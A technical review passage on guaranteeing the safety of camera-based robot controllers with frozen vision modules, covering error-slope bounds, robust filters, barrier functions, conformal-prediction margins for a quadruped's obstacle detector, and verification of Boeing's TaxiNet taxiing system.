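However, Dean and colleagues show that for some loops no weaker condition on the slope would be enough. In the one-number loop, suppose a different module reads every distance about 71% too low, which is an error slope of 1/1.4. The loop then becomes x(t+1) = x(t), and the effect of a push never dies out. Engineers who know only the slope cannot rule out such a module, so they need to know more about the module's errors to guarantee more.

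### Measuring the slope

To estimate s, Dean and colleagues collect a second set of labelled images, densely sampled around each training state, and take the steepest slope they observe. The true slope could be steeper between the samples, so they add a margin. If every point in the neighbourhood lies within δ of a sample, and the observed slope is ŝ, then

s ≤ ŝ(1 + δ/τ) + Lδ/τ.

L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and τ is a distance from the training state beyond which the steepest slope occurs. The engineers cannot get either value from the samples, so they have to assume both.

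This margin can loosen the bound considerably. Suppose the engineers in the illustration above observed a slope of 0.3 with δ = 0.02 m and assume that τ = 0.2 m and L = 1. The formula then gives s ≤ 0.43, and the guaranteed distance for γ = 2 grows from 0.25 m to 0.71 m. The increase is this large because γs is now 0.86, close to the limit of 1. The method also needs many samples. Covering a radius of 0.8 m at this spacing takes about 40 per dimension, or 1,600 around each training state in two dimensions and 2.56 million in four.

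Engineers can therefore disprove a proposed slope by finding a steeper one, but they cannot confirm it from samples alone.

### Simulated driving tests

Dean and colleagues tested the approach on synthetic 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background and on dashboard-camera views from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both cases the controller had to follow a repeating path, and the vehicle moved like a simple mass whose acceleration the controller set in each direction.

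For the circle, they used a linear map from pixels to position. For the car, they tried two methods. One was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. The other was a visual odometry method, which estimates the camera's position by matching features in the current image to those in about 200 stored images with known positions. The errors of all three methods grew with distance from the training data roughly as the slope bound assumes.

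They then compared controllers designed with the condition on γ to two standard designs without it. One was LQG, which estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then acts as though the estimate were correct. A Kalman filter combines each measurement with a prediction, giving more weight to whichever is assumed to be less noisy. Over 200 runs per setting, the controllers with the condition kept the vehicle near the training data, while the standard controllers drove it away until the vision module failed.

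The visual odometry method also worked, although its error can jump when feature matching fails, which may violate the slope bound. Dean and colleagues suggest that the robust controller avoided places where matching fails. This result is encouraging, but it is supported by simulation rather than by the theorem. All the tests used unchanging scenes and paths whose surroundings the researchers had already sampled.

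### How densely the data must cover the states

A guarantee for every path needs a bound on the module's error at every state, because a module with a low average error can still fail at a state on the path. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which a module is exact throughout an interval except at a single point, where it outputs zero. Its average error over the interval is zero. But if the planned path takes an unstable system through that point, the controller receives the wrong position and chooses an action that pushes the system to the edge of the interval. The module fails there too, and the system never returns. Bounding the error at every state takes far more data than bounding the average.

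Dean and Recht obtain such a bound with a simple estimator that averages the position labels of training images similar to the current one. The estimate has error because the similar images come from slightly different positions and because their labels are noisy. Averaging over a wider range of images reduces the error from noise but increases the error from the differences in position.

To collect the data, they drive the vehicle to positions chosen at random across the whole region, using a second, noisier position sensor for both steering and labels. This gives an error bound ε that holds, with high probability, everywhere in a region of radius r. If perfect vision would keep the vehicle within a distance r_max of the centre, the controller can treat the camera estimate as exact as long as

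r_max + γε ≤ r.

Engineers call this "certainty-equivalent" control. The slope s no longer appears, because the data limit the error across the whole region. The module must still be accurate somewhat beyond the area the vehicle is supposed to use.

This approach needs a lot of data. The bound on the performance lost to vision errors shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training images and p is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as many images when p = 2, and about 1,024 times as many when p = 6, as for a camera that can move and turn freely. Calculating the numerical bound, though not running the method, also requires a measure of how smoothly the position varies with the image, which Dean and Recht describe as difficult to obtain.

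In one simulation, a drone with a downward-facing camera was trained on circles with radii of about 35 to 45 m. It followed an ellipse with half-widths of 38 and 40 m, but lost control on one with half-widths of 32 and 40 m, part of which lay outside the training area. The drone did not recover, even though its vision module was briefly accurate again later.

In the other failure, a car lost control even though its path was inside the area where it had collected training images. Its view depended on its heading as well as its position, and the training data had few headings at each position. This failure is easier to overlook because a map of the training positions would not have shown the missing headings. A SLAM system, which builds a map while estimating its own position, completed the same path, but it was not a frozen module because it added new images to its map as it drove.

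### Accuracy in good weather and robustness in bad weather

Dense sampling does not help when the images change for reasons unrelated to the vehicle's state. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a camera whose position measurements become noisier than they were in training, for instance in rain. The filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction by a fixed gain K times the difference between the measured and predicted positions. A high gain improves the estimate when the camera is accurate but passes more noise into it when the camera gets worse.

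They define a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error increases with the variance of the camera noise. They prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity strictly decreases as the error allowed in training conditions increases. The Kalman filter is the most accurate in those conditions and the most sensitive of the filters on this trade-off curve. At the other end, if the system is stable by itself, a filter with K = 0 ignores the camera and has zero sensitivity.

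A constructed example shows the size of the effect. The state follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), where w has variance 1, as does the camera noise in training. The table gives the mean squared error of three filters as the camera noise increases.

| Filter gain K | Noise variance 1 (training) | Noise variance 5 | Noise variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (Kalman) | 0.60 | 2.24 | 8.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.56 | 3.80 |
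| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The Kalman filter is best in training conditions, but a filter with half its gain does better once the noise variance exceeds about 2.4.

Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated path-following vehicle. The controller tracked the path better with a Kalman filter when the noise variance matched the value assumed in the design, but a more robust filter did better when the variance was 25 times that value. The trade-off also appeared with errors sampled from CARLA in clear and rainy weather, even though these errors did not follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes.

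The proof also relies on other assumptions that limit how it applies to vision modules. It assumes that the system is linear, the filter's gain is fixed, and the noise averages to zero and does not depend on the vehicle's position. It therefore does not cover the position-dependent errors in Dean and colleagues' model, or a filter that lowers its gain when rain starts, although such a filter would first have to detect the rain. With a fixed gain, engineers must decide in advance how much worse the camera might get, and they cannot determine that from clear-day data.

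### Leaving a margin for measurement error

Staying close to the training data does not by itself prevent collisions. Robots often use a safety filter to prevent them, but the filter can fail if it relies on a wrong position estimate. One common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its boundary. The filter allows an action only if it would not make h fall too fast, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

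Suppose that h is a robot's distance from a line in metres, and that the filter limits the robot's speed towards the line to h metres per second. If the robot has reached the line but the vision module places it 0.5 m short, the filter still allows it to move at 0.5 m/s, and it crosses the line. If the engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.5 m, they can subtract 0.5 m from the estimated distance, and the robot stops in time.

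Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to more general systems. The margin grows with the error bound, and also with the size of the action when the action's effect depends on the uncertain state. If the error bound is large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) addresses this by constructing regions in which the robot can remain despite the measurement error. The researchers tested the method by driving a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance itself, towards a line it must not cross. They report that the experiments confirmed the guarantee.

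*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) simulated a system with estimation errors chosen to always place it further inside the permitted region than it really was. An ordinary barrier function let the system leave the region, while a version with sufficiently large margins kept it inside.

These methods assume the error bound. A Segway stopping before a line is evidence that the bound and the filter worked together in that test, but it does not show how large the module's error could be against an unfamiliar background.

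### Using data density instead of an error bound

Where no error bound is available, engineers can restrict the robot to states that are common in its training data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a way to do this with a "Lyapunov density model". A simpler density check, which only rejects actions that are rare in the data for the current state, may allow a common action that leads to a state from which every continuation is rare. Similarly, a drone flying towards a tree may be in clear air but already too close to turn.

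The Lyapunov density model looks ahead. Let P(x,u) be the density of the training data at state x and action u, and let x′ be the state that follows. The model starts with G(x,u) = −log P(x,u) and repeatedly replaces it with

max{−log P(x,u), min over u′ of G(x′,u′)}

until the values stop changing. The final G corresponds to the lowest density that the robot will have to pass through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. For example, suppose a state and action have density 0.2, but every continuation passes through a density of 0.01 or less. A simple check with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action, but the Lyapunov density model would reject it.

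The engineers choose the threshold. In Kang's tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, a threshold that was too low let the controller exploit errors in its learned model, and the hopper fell over. When the threshold was too high, the hopper stood still. The method did better than a simple density check on several tasks, including a simulated lunar lander and the control of blood glucose.

In practice, the density and look-ahead values come from learned models, which can also be wrong where data are scarce. Kang reports that a guarantee still holds despite such errors but weakens as they grow. Density is only a rough substitute for accuracy. An encoder that drops a direction of motion will drop it even where training data are dense, and no density threshold would reveal that.

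### Planning a route with a map of the error

In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) return to an explicit error bound but let it vary from place to place. They train a small projection that reduces DINOv2 features to a few numbers that vary linearly with the robot's state. The training also rewards projections from which the full state can be worked out over several time steps, which should help preserve the information a controller needs.

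The researchers then fix the projection and use labelled images to fit a smooth function b(x), which is meant to exceed the projection's error at each state x. A planner uses b(x) to choose a route and a feedback controller together. It computes a "tube" around the route containing every state the robot could reach, given the possible vision errors and disturbances, and requires the whole tube to avoid obstacles. The robot is guaranteed to respect all its constraints for the length of the plan if the real vision errors stay within b(x) and the assumed limits on disturbances and on the approximation of the robot's dynamics hold.

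The planner's objective penalises the size of the tube, which grows more slowly where b(x) is small, so the planner gathers information by favouring routes with a clear view. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, Leeman and colleagues covered the middle of the scene with a nearly opaque patch. The planned route went around the patch, with a tube cost of 2,710, compared with 3,410 for a controller that planned its route as though vision were perfect. In a simulated drone task, the tube costs were 3,120 and 3,130, and both controllers succeeded in every run. Planning for information therefore seems to help mainly when some routes have much better views than others.

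Unlike the slope s, the function b(x) is easy to test on new labelled images. In the car park, a version fitted to 50 images covered the error at 91.4% of 500 randomly chosen states, and a version fitted to 1,500 images covered 99%. But the guarantee requires b(x) to cover the error at every state along the robot's possible paths, and the fitting procedure lets some errors exceed the bound so that a few outliers do not inflate it everywhere.

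The car violated a constraint in 12 of 750 simulated runs (1.6%), compared with 6.5% for the controller that ignored vision errors when planning. If all the assumptions had held and the planner had solved its problem exactly, there would have been no violations. Errors above b(x) most likely caused them.

Leeman and colleagues also tested the method on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which used its onboard camera to reach a goal in an office. In all three runs it stayed inside the computed tube and avoided the furniture. The method can therefore run on a real robot, but three runs are too few to estimate its failure rate well. Even if it failed 63% of the time, three runs in a row would all succeed about 5% of the time.

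The bound is most reliable near the images used to fit it. For a similar environment, Leeman and colleagues propose refitting b(x) on new labelled images without retraining the rest of the system. They also mention that conformal prediction could give a statistical guarantee beyond the sampled data. This method uses errors on a calibration set to compute a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Both methods still require collecting images that represent the places where the robot will work.

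## Calibrating a quadruped's obstacle detector for every position it might reach

To keep a quadruped robot from walking into furniture, Dixit and colleagues enlarged the box around every obstacle its vision module detected, and used conformal prediction to decide by how much. The module, a pre-trained network called 3DETR, uses depth-camera data to draw a three-dimensional box around each object it detects. The researchers kept its weights fixed in the main version of their method. Its boxes can be too small or in the wrong place, so a planner that treats them as exact may steer the robot into a chair leg. Boxes that are much too large would block clear routes.

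### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Conformal prediction starts from a "nonconformity score", which measures how wrong the module was on one example. For a detected chair, the score could be how far the sides of the predicted box must move outwards to enclose the real chair. Engineers compute the score for each of N examples in a calibration set and sort the scores. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1).

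With 400 examples and a tolerance of 15%, k must be at least 0.85 × 401 = 340.85, so the engineers use the 341st smallest score as the margin. This works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this requirement.

The resulting 85% is an average over many possible calibration sets. Engineers have only one set, and if it happens to contain few hard examples, the margin will be too small for every later prediction. With 400 examples, the share of new examples that the 341st score covers varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and nearly half of all sets would give less than 85%.

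Dixit and colleagues wanted a margin that reaches 85% coverage for 99% of calibration sets. This requires a higher rank, the 357th smallest of 400 scores, which the standard formula would give for a tolerance of about 11%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee to enlarge ellipsoids around detected obstacles. Conformal thresholds can also determine when a runtime monitor raises a warning or, as in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), help a robot switch between policies.

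### Why views from one policy are not enough

Dixit and colleagues explain why the guarantee fails if engineers collect calibration examples by letting the robot walk around and scoring each view. The engineers record views while the planner uses the original boxes, and compute a margin from those views. Once they enlarge the boxes by that margin, the planner chooses different routes, and the views along those routes no longer come from the distribution that produced the margin. Recalibrating on the new routes gives another margin, which changes the routes again.

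Suppose the robot originally walks between two chairs and sees both from the front, where a margin of 0.05 m is enough. Enlarging the boxes by this margin closes the gap, so the robot walks around behind the chairs instead. If the detector needs a margin of 0.4 m from there, the 0.05 m margin is too small for the new route.

A guarantee for single views would also be weak over a whole run. If each view had a 15% chance of missing part of a chair, independently of the others, only about 4% of runs with 20 views would have no misses. Real views resemble one another, so misses tend to cluster and more runs have none, but the guarantee does not determine how many.

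### Scoring each room by its worst view

The remedy is to treat a whole room as one example. Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms, each measuring 8 m × 8 m and containing one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. In each room, they ran the detector from the same 2,000 positions and found the smallest enlargement that would enclose all visible chairs from every position. This is the room's score:

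U_i = min{q : A_i(s) ⊆ B_i(s) + Δ_q for every position s}.

A_i(s) is the space inside the true boxes of the chairs visible from position s in room i, B_i(s) is the space inside the predicted boxes, and adding Δ_q moves each side of every predicted box outwards by q. If a room had only three positions, and the predicted boxes had to be expanded by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 m at them, the room's score would be 0.7 m.

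The score does not depend on the policy, because it covers every sampled position that a policy could choose. The rooms are drawn independently, so the ranking argument applies to them, but not to the views along a route. The researchers then enlarge every predicted box by the chosen score. With 99% confidence over the random draw of the calibration set, the enlarged boxes fully enclose every visible chair from every sampled position in at least 85% of new rooms.

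During a run, the robot combines its views by keeping only the space that every view so far has marked as occupied. If each view's boxes contain the chairs, so does their intersection. The boxes differ from view to view, so the intersection soon becomes much smaller than the first enlarged boxes, and the robot gets through gaps that initially looked closed. But a single view that misses part of a chair marks that part as free for the rest of the run. The intersection is therefore safe only if all views in the run are correct, which the worst-case score is designed to ensure.

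Chairs hidden from a position do not count towards its score. The planner avoids them by keeping the robot out of space it has not yet seen, and its safety filter rejects any action that would make a collision inevitable. As long as the map's free space contains no chairs and the planner keeps the robot inside it, the robot cannot hit one. The 85% guarantee for detection is therefore also an 85% guarantee against collisions.

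### Results in simulated rooms

The worst-case margin was 0.75 m. Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a version that averages the misdetection rate over positions as well as rooms, and its margin was 0.05 m. The detector was apparently almost right from most positions and badly wrong from a few.

In 100 new rooms, the robot had no collisions when it used the worst-case margin, although it reached the goal slightly less often than with the other versions. The researchers also counted misdetections, meaning runs in which the robot's map at some point showed part of a chair as free space. At each of several tolerances, the misdetection rate stayed below the tolerance with the worst-case version and exceeded it with the averaged version. When the researchers placed a single chair directly between the robot and its goal, the collision rate exceeded the 15% tolerance with both the averaged version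 and the unmodified detector.

To vary the policy-induced shift, they changed the planner's weight on the remaining distance to the goal from 1 to 10. They measured the shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the robot's visited states and the calibration states, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ.

| Version | Planner weight | Divergence | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
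|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

With more shift, the averaged version's misdetections rose from 54% to 64%, but its collisions fell from 14% to 2%. Dixit and colleagues write that both rise with more shift, which their figures do not support for collisions. With 100 rooms per setting, the rise in misdetections could be chance, but the fall in collisions is probably too large to be. A missed chair leg causes a collision only if the robot's route crosses it, and the new weight probably changed the routes. A low collision rate with one planner is therefore weak evidence that the detector will be safe with another.

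The researchers also tried fine-tuning the detector before calibrating it. The usual training loss penalises a box equally for being too small and too large, so they replaced it with one that puts the most weight on enclosing the whole object. Fine-tuning and calibration need separate rooms. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. With 300 for fine-tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of runs. One reason is that a smaller calibration set requires a score further into the tail. The formula gives the 94th smallest score for 100 rooms, compared with the 357th smallest for 400.

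### Results in real rooms

Dixit and colleagues then tested the method on a Unitree Go1 in 30 arrangements of real chairs. The worst-case version, with a margin of 0.73 m calibrated in simulation, was safe in 90% of the trials. The averaged version, with a margin of 0.02 m, had a misdetection in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Some arrangements had passages about 1.8 m wide, of which the larger margin left only about 0.4 m free, but the robot's paths were still about as long as those of the averaged version.

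The comparison between the two versions is convincing, but the 90% figure is less precise because it comes from 27 successes in 30 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The guarantee also does not strictly apply to these trials, because the calibration rooms had one to five simulated chairs and the real rooms had four to eight. The result suggests the margin can tolerate some environment shift, but the theorem does not predict how much.

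### Where the guarantee stops

The method assumes that obstacles do not move. Once the robot has marked a patch of floor as free, it never changes that patch to occupied, so it would miss a person who later stepped there, even if the detector were calibrated on more rooms.

The guarantee also covers only the 2,000 sampled positions. The planner builds its routes from these positions, but the robot takes images between them as well. If the positions were spread evenly over the room, they would be about 18 cm apart. Extending the guarantee to the gaps would require a limit on how quickly the detector's error changes with position, similar to the slope in the work of Dean and colleagues. A robot that turns as it walks would also need calibration views at several headings, since its camera sees only 70° at a time.

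*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder form of the same difficulty. The robot must keep a different distance from each kind of object, such as 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars. It builds a map that gives every cell a probability for each label. Those probabilities depend on all the views so far, so the score has to be the worst error over entire paths. Because there are infinitely many paths, the researchers approximate this maximum using a finite set of them. They too assume that objects don't move and that the robot knows its own position.

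Errors in the robot's estimated position are especially harmful when it combines views by intersecting their boxes. The real Go1 estimated its position from camera images and motion sensors. If that estimate drifts by 20 cm between two views, boxes that were correct relative to the robot are misaligned by 20 cm on the map, and their intersection may cut off part of a chair. Dixit and colleagues assume that the position is known, so their margin does not allow for drift.

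Finally, new rooms must come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. Even then, the 15% tolerance applies to rooms, so a robot that works every day in a room within that 15% could fail there repeatedly, because the detector, the furniture and the bad viewing positions all stay the same.

### Obstacles that react to the robot

For moving obstacles, researchers usually predict each one's path and keep the robot outside a safety radius around the prediction. Engineers calculate that radius from prediction errors, but pedestrians react to the robot, so a new plan changes those errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Allowing for the worst case over every possible plan would be very cautious, so they change the plan in stages and limit the effect of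 each change.

At each stage, they run the current plan many times and compute a conformal radius q from the pedestrians' deviations. Before changing the plan, they add the most that the change could alter a pedestrian's path. The size of the change depends on the next radius, so they need a bound κ on how much the required radius can grow per unit of change in the radius the planner uses. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the next radius is

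(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 m. Reducing the radius straight to 1 m could be unsafe, because a plan that passes closer to pedestrians might make them deviate by more than 1 m.

In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the radius settled at about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the required 90% of runs. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell to nearly zero early on and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. The extra term made less difference in a simulation with quadcopters, probably because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and the shift was small.

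The guarantee requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react and an initial radius already known to be safe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to other controllers, adding an offset whenever the policy changes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends it to several robots whose margins affect one another's behaviour. These methods address errors in predicting motion, whereas Dixit and colleagues address errors in detecting objects.

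### Margins for a changed environment

Robust conformal prediction allows new examples to come from a different distribution than the calibration examples, provided the two distributions of scores differ by no more than an assumed limit. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a fraction ρ of new examples may have arbitrarily large scores and the remaining scores may each increase by up to ε. The margin is then a higher-ranked calibration score plus ε.

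To illustrate with the chair detector and made-up values for the shift, suppose that up to 5% of rooms in a new building could be arbitrarily difficult, and that each of the others could require up to 0.1 m more margin than before. The 5% uses up a third of the 15% tolerance, so the margin must cover about 90% of the original distribution. The formula sets the margin at the 362nd smallest of the 400 scores plus 0.1 m, whereas the basic method uses the 341st smallest score. If ρ reached 15% instead of 5%, no finite margin would be enough. Because each room's score already accounts for its worst sampled position, this margin would also cover policy-induced shift.

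The allowances are hard to set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such methods depend on quantities comparing the old and new distributions, which are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data. Using a single score per room makes the comparison easier, but engineers still need scores from the new building, and those require labelled rooms. If they had enough labelled rooms, they could recalibrate there instead.

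Rahaman and colleagues reduce the need for such data by assuming that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates how the environment has changed. They train a diffusion model, a network that generates synthetic data, to produce nonconformity scores for a given value of that quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates scores for that value, and computes a margin from them. It then adds an allowance for the difference between the generated and real scores. The researchers estimate that difference with some data from the new conditions or, if they have none, from the most similar conditions they have seen.

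They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model was trained on data from five of the ten shifted environments. A vehicle that planned only once often violated the safety distance when its margins came from the original calibration data. Using generated scores without the extra allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, the method reached its 90% target in all ten environments, including the five not used for training, and safety was nearly perfect.

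Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the margins failed to contain the obstacles' true paths, so, as in the planner-weight test, few collisions did not mean that the margins were valid. With 500 to 1,000 generated scores, each planning step took less than half a second, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the planning calculation alone.

The safety guarantee also requires the planner to find a feasible route at every step, which becomes harder as the margins grow. Four of the five new environments lay between those used to train the diffusion model, so the experiment mostly tested interpolation. The margin could still be too small after a change that doesn't affect the observable quantity, such as a new kind of obstacle moving at a familiar speed. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

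### Adjusting the margin during operation

Engineers can avoid estimating the shift in advance if the robot receives correct labels while it works. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a robot that keeps different distances from different kinds of object. The robot gives each object a set of possible labels and keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. A larger model or a person later supplies the correct labels. If any nearby object's set left out the correct label, the robot raises its threshold so that later sets include more labels. If none did, it lowers the threshold slightly.

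This rule keeps the long-run error rate near its target under any shift, including one caused by the robot's own movements. The step size, which sets how strongly the rule reacts to each error, determines how quickly the guarantee tightens. With a target of 10%, an initial setting of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the average error rate is proven to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.9 points after 1,000. Errors can also cluster, for instance just after the robot enters an unfamiliar room. Because the labels arrive late, the guarantee for the robot's current surroundings is looser by an amount that grows with the delay and the speed of the shift.

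Across 2,195 simulated runs, the robot violated the required distances 25.5% of the time when it considered only the shapes of objects, 13.1% when it used the most likely label, and 9.8% when it used the adaptive sets. However, it completed the task in 13.8% of runs with the sets, compared with 18.4% with the most likely label. In 30 trials on a Unitree Go2 in two indoor scenes, the sets contained the correct label 90.73% of the time, against a target of 90%, while the most likely label was correct 58% of the time.

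The proof assumes perfect labels, but the labels on the real robot came from Grounding-DINO, another detector, which can make mistakes. The guarantee also applies only once the robot has learned the relevant categories. Until then, the robot may treat a new kind of hazard as an ordinary obstacle and keep no extra distance from it.

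## Verifying a camera-based controller that keeps an aircraft on the centreline

The goal of formal verification is to prove that a system starting in a given set of states never reaches an unsafe one, whereas a conformal margin tolerates a chosen rate of failures. Much of the research on such proofs for camera-based control uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. A neural network estimates two quantities from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing: the cross-track position p (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error θ (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A simple steering law converts these estimates into a steering angle. The network's weights stay fixed while the aircraft taxis.

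Several different networks go by this name. Boeing's has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a much smaller one that takes 8 × 16 grey pixels, so proofs about it do not apply to Boeing's. To produce this input, they crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divide the rest into 128 squares, average the brightest pixels in each square, and shift the result so that the mean brightness is always 0.5. This keeps the painted lines visible and removes most of the differences in overall brightness.

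### Why checking single images is not enough

Verification tools for neural networks can prove "local robustness", meaning that changing each pixel of a given image by at most δ moves the network's output by at most ε. Such a proof covers only images close to recorded ones. It also doesn't establish how large an ε the aircraft can tolerate, which depends on the steering law, the aircraft's motion and the order in which errors occur.

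A proof about a whole run needs a model of which images the camera could produce at each position, but nobody can specify every pixel array that looks like a runway seen from 2 m left of the centreline. Checking every possible image is infeasible, because there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ of them even if each of the 128 pixels could only be black or white. The aircraft's state, by contrast, has only two numbers, so dividing each into 128 intervals gives a grid of just 16,384 cells. Researchers have tried to link states to images, or directly to estimates, with simulators, generative networks, tables of measured errors and camera geometry.

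### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can render an image for any state, but only one at a time, so testing in simulation can find failures but cannot rule them out. Searching for failures this way is called falsification. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied it to Boeing's system using VerifAI, a toolkit that searches a range of conditions for cases where a system violates a requirement. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and ran each test for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane.

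Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 m away, so Fremont and colleagues mostly used a weaker requirement that gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there. In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9% of the time.

The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it steered off the runway at an intersection where the painted markings disappear. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons, when the images were bright. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and the erratic behaviour stopped when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator.

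They then repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all the failures. Most of the experiments with frozen encoders described earlier lack such a test.

Fremont and colleagues also retrained the network on new images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
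|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the intersection but worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. The researchers also trained the network from the random sample further, using 20% more images. It met the requirement in 85% of runs when the added images showed random conditions, 82% when they showed conditions in which it had failed, and 73% when they showed only the intersection. Concentrating on known failures can evidently reduce accuracy elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues note that even a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

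### Searching for damaging sequences of images

Julian and colleagues looked for failures caused by small disturbances to the images, like those that skid marks or puddles might produce. Their small network did well without disturbances. In 400 simulated runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline after 20 seconds and never much more than 1 m away.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The camera takes one image per second. Searching over 128 pixel values at every step would be impractical, so a verification tool finds, for each image, the disturbance of a given size that pushes the rudder furthest to one side. The search then only has to choose a side and a size for each image.

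The search found no failure when pixels changed by at most 0.027, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With changes of up to 0.028, it found a sequence of 26 images that took the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. At 0.035, always pushing the aircraft to the same side did not cause a failure, but turning it first to the right and then sharply to the left did. Under the same limit on each image's disturbance, a run can therefore be safe or end in failure depending on the order of the disturbances, and a robustness proof for single images cannot distinguish the two.

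The search also revealed that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the disturbances from other starting points along the taxiway, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed in a gap. Random disturbances would not have uncovered this weakness, because even with the most effective of 5,000 at each step, the aircraft never went more than 5 m off the centreline.

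The most likely failure depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. Julian and colleagues assume that disturbance sizes are normally distributed and independent from one image to the next. Under this assumption, a failure with 11 disturbances of 0.04 is more likely than the one with 26 disturbances of 0.028. A real skid mark would stay in view for several images and would be unlikely to match the worst pattern for the network each time.

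### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) produced a proof for the small network by replacing the camera with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, trained alongside it, can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the position p, the heading θ and two "latent variables", free numbers that account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They trained it on 10,000 simulated images from a 200 m stretch of runway.

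Feeding the generator's output into TaxiNet gives a single network that takes four numbers and returns the estimates p̂ and θ̂. The steering law is

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

with p̂ in metres and the angles in degrees. During a time step Δt, the aircraft's state changes to

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ,
θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where the speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 m.

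Katz and colleagues divide the positions from −11 to 11 m and the headings from −30° to 30° into 128 × 128 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles, φ_min and φ_max, over all states in the cell and all allowed values of the latent variables. After one step, the state must satisfy

p_min + vΔt sin θ_min ≤ p′ ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max,
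θ_min + (v/L)Δt tan φ_min ≤ θ′ ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max.

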